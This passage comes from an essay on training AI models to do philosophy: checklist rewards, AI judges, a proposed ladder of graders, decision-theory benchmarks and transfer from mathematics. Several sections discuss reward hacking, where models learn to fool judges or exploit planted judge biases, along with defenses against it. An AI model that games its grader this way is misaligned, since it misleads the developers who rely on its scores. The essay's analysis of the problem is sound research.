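Several methods make the reward harder to exploit. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout removes some checklist items at random at every step, so the checklist keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor* itself tries to repair faulty checklists before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the paper that introduced the first method, tracks hacking by checking whether the training judge's scores diverge from a stronger judge's. This divergence would be a useful warning in philosophy too, provided the stronger judge doesn't overlook the same flaws as the training judge.

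### Checklists for moral reasoning

Researchers have already trained models on moral questions this way. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral cases and 23,018 checklist items. Experts wrote the items to describe what good reasoning about each case should include, such as identifying the relevant considerations and explaining how they bear on one another. Several conclusions can therefore earn a high score, much as in LMCA. In part of the benchmark, models must reason within a given theory, such as utilitarianism.

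Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these checklists as rewards in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*. Having GPT-5 judge every attempt was too expensive, so they trained a small model to imitate its decisions. The best training method raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 on everyday dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on reasoning within a theory.

How much of the improvement reflects better moral reasoning is unclear. The small judge appears to have scored both the training attempts and the final results, so the final scores would also reflect whatever the models had learned about its mistakes. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87 percent of decisions about everyday dilemmas but only 69 percent of those about theories, yet the gains were just as large on the theories. If the models had mainly learned to reason better, scores from GPT-5 or a panel of philosophers should show similar gains.

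Zhang and colleagues also found that high-scoring moral answers resembled one another more than high-scoring mathematical solutions did. They conclude that training on moral reasoning doesn't need methods that preserve variety. But the similarity may come from the checklists rather than from morality, because a checklist names the considerations an answer should mention, and answers that mention them all come out alike.

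### The ladder of graders

A judge would be limited by the experts it learned from even if nobody could fool it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay published by Forethought in July 2026, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to overcome this limit. Human philosophers would grade models, and developers would use the grades to train models that are somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers. Those models would then grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder".

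The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher famous for his work on ethics and personal identity. Many readers can see that Parfit's work is excellent, and very few could have written it. This seems true, but graders on the ladder have to make a finer comparison, like judging which of two drafts by Parfit contains the better argument. An undergraduate who can tell Parfit's work from a classmate's could still have no idea which draft is better. Parfit's readers also had help from decades of published criticism, and Parfit, unlike the AI being graded, hadn't gone through millions of rounds of training to impress them.

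Wang's experiments are discouraging here because small models learned to fool judges that were mostly larger than they were, and on the ladder the judges would be weaker than the models they grade. More hopefully, better judges were fooled less deeply. If each generation is a better judge than the last, the later rungs might be safer than the first, but Wang's 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of a judge's own quality from that of how much better it was than the model it judged.

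Graders on the ladder would score skill in argument rather than agreement with the conclusion, as LMCA's raters do. Bentham's Bulldog allows one exception, which is that a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, counts as evidence of bad reasoning. The exception is reasonable, but it lets graders' opinions affect the scores again. Some philosophers find the claim that a surgeon should secretly kill one patient to save five almost as absurd, and they would mark down a skilful utilitarian for making it.

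The essay acknowledges that the ladder might fail. The ideal Kantian might be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, so that greater skill leads to several rival theories rather than to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog doubts this, because enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy may do the same for a moral theory. But biologists also had fossils and experiments. The essay also suggests training several models and trusting the conclusions they agree on. Their agreement would be better evidence if each ladder began with a different group of philosophers.

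### How a small bias grows or shrinks

Suppose the first group of graders compares utilitarian and Kantian essays of equal quality and prefers the utilitarian one 51 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. A model that starts neutral and trains on these grades with a $\beta$ of 0.1 will write the utilitarian essay about 60 percent of the time.

This model now becomes the grader. Let $c$ be the share of its lean as a writer, measured in log-odds, that carries over to its grading. If every generation starts from a neutral model, the reward gap after $n$ rounds is

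$$g_n = \left(\frac{c}{\beta}\right)^n g_0$$

The bias shrinks if $c$ is smaller than $\beta$ and grows if it is larger. The table shows how often the graders prefer the utilitarian essay when $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Lean carried over | First graders | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 50.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 51% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
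| 50% | 51% | 55% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A bias too small for anyone to notice among the first philosophers could therefore decide the outcome within a few rounds. The problem would be worse if developers built each generation on the previous one, as they might to save money. Each generation's new bias would then add to the old one, and the total would grow if any of the old bias carried over.

Human graders could limit the bias. If the original philosophers supplied three-quarters of every score, the preference in the 20 percent row would level off at about 51.5 percent. But the ladder is meant to reach essays that are too good for those philosophers to grade, so their share of the score would have to fall just when the bias could grow most.

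More skilled graders might also correct the bias. A model that had become good at spotting weak replies might notice that its predecessors had been too easy on utilitarian ones, which would make $c$ very small or even negative. Bentham's Bulldog's hope depends on this happening. We couldn't tell from the grades alone whether the bias had been corrected, because the arithmetic is the same if the utilitarian essays really are slightly better. In that case, the 50 percent row shows the ladder working, with a faint ability to recognise good philosophy growing into a strong one.

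Researchers could measure the carry-over by planting a bias of their own. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put known biases into a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. On a ladder, researchers could give the first graders a slight preference for an irrelevant feature, such as opening an essay with a thought experiment. If that preference rose from 51 to 58 percent over three rounds, they could reasonably expect the ladder to magnify the first philosophers' other leanings too.

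## Whether skill learned on checkable problems carries over to philosophy

A developer who doesn't trust any grader, human or artificial, could train a model only on questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over to philosophy. Some of these questions could come from philosophy itself, because a fair amount of philosophical work has right answers.

### Philosophy with right answers

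Some parts of philosophical work can be checked, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to answer philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and either can be disputed in later work. Lean checks the arguments that have a formal version. Someone still has to judge whether the formal version means the same as the original.

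Proofs of impossibility theorems can also be checked. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of conditions that each seem necessary for fairness. A verifier could reward a model for proving results like this, but the theorem doesn't show which of the conditions to give up.

A model can also be right or wrong about how a philosopher argued. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion of an argument from an encyclopedia of philosophy and asked for the missing part. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score requires finding the right claims without adding others. Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. When the researchers told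 Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

On questions that asked for the conclusion, removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. The models could apparently reproduce these well-known arguments without the passage, so a high score might reflect memory more than an ability to follow an unfamiliar argument. Another model assigned the scores, and its grades agreed only moderately with a human grader's, so this check is much less reliable than checking a proof in Lean.

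### Calculating what a theory recommends

DTBench, the decision theory test in Cooper and colleagues' index, separates questions that have right answers from questions that don't. It covers situations in which a person's choice is evidence about what someone else has done. The other party could be, for example, a copy of that person or someone who predicted the choice. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked all the answers.

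The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very good predictor of people's choices has put a million dollars in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Should you take only the closed box, or both?

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

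Now consider two questions about this case:

- How accurate must the predictor be for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box?
- Should you take one box?

In Newcomb's problem, the question of how accurate the predictor must be for one box to be worth more than both has a right answer. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars on average and both are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$. One box is worth more when $p$ is above 0.5005. Decision theorists of all schools would agree with this calculation, but they disagree about whether to take one box or both.

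DTBench has 407 questions with right answers and another 130 that probe a model's attitudes. Epoch AI explains that the attitude questions don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Guessing would score 40 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scores 98 percent.

Two models could answer all 407 questions correctly and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because working out what a theory recommends doesn't require accepting the theory. Even a proof that a theory has unwelcome results leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a seller offers you two closed boxes for a dollar each, and you can buy at most one. The seller has predicted your choice, with 75 percent accuracy, and has put three dollars in every box you were predicted not to buy. At least one box must contain money, so you must think at least one of them has a 50 percent or higher chance of containing it.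 That box seems worth at least $1.50, so a causal decision theorist buys one. But the seller foresees the purchase 75 percent of the time, so the purchased box contains money only 25 percent of the time, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

A model can check every step of this calculation. Whether it refutes causal decision theory depends on whether a rational person could accept such a bet. A defender of the theory can reply that the seller has found a way to punish rational people.

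### Whether attitudes change with skill

Models' attitudes to decision theories seem to change as they get better at the questions with right answers. Using an earlier version of the dataset, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. More recently, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 attempts. Under this theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed outside academic philosophy, people should choose as if they were deciding for every copy or accurate simulation of their own reasoning. Like evidential decision theory, it recommends taking one box.

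The correlation between skill and attitude could mean that skilled reasoners discover that taking one box is right. It could also mean that models picked up their preference from online forums where Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is popular, and improved at the calculations for other reasons. The correlation can't distinguish these explanations, and philosophers disagree about whether taking one box is right. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks their theory is wrong.

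Training on something measurable can also change a model's attitudes without giving it any new arguments. Suppose a model plays a game against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. The developer grades each attempt by its average score against the model's other attempts. When the model cooperates in half of its attempts, cooperating earns 0 on average and defecting earns 1, so training makes defection more common until the model defects in every attempt and earns 0.

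After researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games like this, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. That theory recommends defecting because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two switched the other way. The researchers designed a simplified game to produce the effect with few resources.

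The developer could instead have compared whole models by how many points each earned when playing its own copies. A model that always cooperates would then earn 1 and one that always defects would earn 0. The points are objective in both cases, but each way of counting them favours one of the two theories, and the theories imply different answers about which way shows what is rational.

### Extended reasoning and the quality of judgments

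Developers train models to reason at length mostly on mathematics and programming, so one test of transfer is whether this reasoning helps with philosophical arguments. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models on judging critiques in LMCA, with one model in each pair using extended reasoning and the other not. The model with extended reasoning did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one. Its ranking error was at most 0.015 lower and at most 0.014 higher, and on average about 0.001 lower. The margin of error on each score was around 0.02.

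The researchers' best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't generalise to conceptual questions, since they think longer reasoning can help with such questions in principle. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. In six of the pairs, both versions were the same model with a setting changed. If training on mathematics had made such a model better at philosophy, the improvement might appear even with extended reasoning turned off, and the comparison would miss it. In the other four pairs, the models were trained separately. The version with extended reasoning did slightly better in three of these and worse in one, but four pairs are too few to show much either way.

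### What training on mathematics does elsewhere

A more direct test is to train a model on mathematics and see what else improves. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained by others, using an index that is positive when other areas improve along with mathematics and negative when they get worse. The gains carried over in only some of the models. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics helped with unfamiliar mathematics problems, but much less with other subjects. The largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on, although logic is about as close to mathematics as any part of philosophy.

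In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A developer therefore can't predict from the training problems alone whether the skill will carry over.

Part of the explanation is that training changes which strategies a model tries. Cheng and colleagues had the Qwen model answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though the original model might have produced it with more attempts.

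In their simplified theory, training keeps only the strategies that work most widely on problems resembling the new question, and it leaves the proportions among them unchanged. Suppose a model approaches philosophical arguments in three ways: deriving consequences, looking for counterexamples, and checking for ambiguous words. Suppose also that the first two work equally widely in mathematics. The third seldom helps there, because mathematicians define their terms.

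| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Derive consequences from the premises | 50% | 62.5% |
| Look for a counterexample | 30% | 37.5% |
| Check whether a word changes its meaning | 20% | 0% |

This training would help the model find Gettier's counterexample to the definition of knowledge. But it would make the model unable to notice when an essay about lying to patients confuses what a patient wants to hear with what is good for the patient. Real training is less extreme than the theory, but it could still make a model better at some parts of philosophy and worse at others, and an average score would not show the difference.

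Skill may transfer better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. Models trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with a verifier. On open-ended tasks, the gains from a verifier levelled off whatever the training questions were, and larger gains required a reward model.

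This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train philosophical skill with a verifier alone. However, judges scored the open-ended tasks, and a reward model may teach a style that judges like, while a verifier doesn't reward style. Some of the difference may therefore have nothing to do with skill. A better experiment for philosophy would train a model on mathematics alone and compare its LMCA scores before and after.

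### The rise of the Conceptual Reasoning Index

Despite these mixed results, models have been getting steadily better at the tasks in Cooper and colleagues' index. The weights of LMCA, ACCoRD and DTBench explain its estimated ceiling, which assumes perfect scores on everything except LMCA, where the experts' ratings are noisy:

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1, still well short of that. But Cooper and colleagues saw no sign that the roughly linear rise since late 2024 was levelling off.

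A rising index could mean that skill from checkable subjects has carried over to philosophy, but 40 percent of its weight is on tests that can be checked mechanically. A program can detect inconsistent probabilities without any philosophical judgment, and the DTBench questions that count toward the index have an answer key. If DTBench scores are rescaled so that guessing earns 0, a model that answers 98 percent correctly scores about 97, which adds 19 points to its index. The best models can barely improve on DTBench, so further increases in their index will have to come mainly from LMCA and ACCoRD. LMCA scores are better evidence about philosophy than the index, and they have also been rising.

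General capability rose over the same period. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. The two indices use different scales, so their rates of increase can't be compared, but both rose at a roughly steady rate over nearly the same period. Training on checkable problems may have caused both increases. But developers also used more and better text, more human ratings and larger models during those years, any of which could have improved philosophical judgment directly.

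The most generally capable models aren't always the best at conceptual reasoning. Claude Fable 5 does better than Anthropic's other models on many outside tests but worse than Opus 5 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Two other companies' best models on such tests also weren't their best on the index. But in the 2025 comparison on LMCA, newer and larger models from each company were generally better at judging arguments, which would be surprising if the two abilities were almost unrelated. So williawa (2026) seems to go too far in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* by describing models' relative weakness in conceptual reasoning as almost independent of their overall capability.

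### Competence by default

Bentham's Bulldog, in the essay published by Forethought, suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI might become good at philosophy without any training aimed at it. The argument is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproducing, and being right about Newcomb's problem didn't help with that. But evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, and they used it to learn things that no observation can verify, such as that stars still exist after they have moved out of view for good, or that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false signs of age. If philosophical knowledge came as a by-product of selection for something else, it could also come as a by-product of training on mathematics and science. Developers can also aim at philosophical skill more directly than evolution did.

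A possible objection is that people know some of these truths only because the truths are about people. If moral facts are facts about what we would value after reflection, it isn't surprising that we have some access to them. According to the essay, this can't explain knowledge of whether God exists or whether the present moment is special, since neither depends on our attitudes. Another worry is that some knowledge, such as why pain is bad, might require consciousness. AI systems could pick up the relevant intuitions from human writing, according to the essay, and if they couldn't, developers could try to build conscious ones.

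The analogy is weaker than these replies suggest, because it depends on people having the philosophical knowledge in question. Its most convincing examples are claims that almost nobody doubts. On the questions where a developer would want help, such as utilitarianism or free will, people with the same evolved ability to reason have reached incompatible conclusions. The philosopher Sharon Street draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution about ethics. She argues that if our moral intuitions exist because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched moral facts that don't depend on us.

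The main difficulty, which the essay itself raises, is that better reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent. A utilitarian model and a Kantian one could both become much better at philosophy and still disagree more than before. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether this would happen, and gives perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

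How likely AI systems are to become competent at philosophy by default depends partly on how much philosophy differs from other subjects. Timothy Williamson thinks it is a science like any other, and that its methods differ from those of physics or mathematics no more than theirs differ from each other. If so, skill in those subjects should help a great deal. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is exceptional, because people have formal accounts of proof and of learning from evidence but nothing comparable for philosophy. Even if Williamson is right about how philosophers work, developers could still have a problem, because a model's bad reasoning about ethics may never produce a recognizably wrong result, as bad reasoning about physics eventually will.

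### Choosing a method by its track record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed using checkable questions to choose which AI system to consult on philosophy. As Forethought's essay describes it, developers would build several very capable systems that reason by different rules. The systems would differ in how much they rely on intuitions and in whether they prefer simple theories or theories that fit the data more closely. They might also differ in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. The developers would test them all on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put their philosophical questions to the system with the best record. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan.

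Training on checkable problems is attractive because nobody has to grade any philosophy. People also rely on track records in ordinary life, trusting someone's judgment on a question they can't check because that person has been right about many they could. A good record on checkable problems would also rule out many bad methods, such as those whose answers change with the wording of a question or are much too confident.

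A test record can't distinguish methods that differ only on questions outside the test. Suppose methods A and B both score an answer by adding up points for evidence, simplicity and fit with intuition. Both give intuition half weight on factual questions. On moral questions, A still gives it half weight, but B gives it double weight. The table applies both methods to the questions of whether a heavy ball falls faster than a light one in a vacuum and whether a surgeon may secretly kill one patient to save five.

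| Answer | Evidence | Simplicity | Intuition | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fall together | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The heavy ball falls faster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The surgeon may kill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The surgeon may not kill | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A and B give the same answer about the balls, and they will give the same answer to every other factual question because they follow the same rule on those questions. Their scores will therefore be equal, whether high or low, even though A's answer permits the surgeon to kill and B's doesn't.

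A supporter of the proposal could say that B is suspect because it treats moral intuitions as a special case, and that simpler methods have usually done better on checkable questions. This is a reasonable argument for A, but it is a philosophical one, and the test results don't favour A or B. A defender of B could reply that intuitions about falling objects can be tested by observation, whereas intuitions about killing may be the main evidence about ethics, so the two deserve different weights.

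The essay acknowledges that reasoning that is good in checkable subjects might not be good elsewhere, and that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. It expresses hope that the training that produces very capable systems will also give them better intuitions, free of human failings such as caring no more about a million deaths than about a thousand. It also suggests combining the views of several successful methods. This would help if the methods' errors were independent, but the combined view of methods like A and B would mostly depend on how many of each the developers had included.

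Developers could make the test more relevant by including questions that philosophers once argued about and that evidence or proof later settled. Kant thought that people could know the geometry of physical space without observation, but physicists later found that space doesn't have the geometry he had in mind. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1850, measure its confidence in Kant's view, and compare methods of reasoning by how well they did on many such cases. This would test whether a method can lead a model to doubt a principle that nearly everyone finds obvious. But all of these cases would be ones that evidence or proof could settle, and the dispute about the surgeon may not be.
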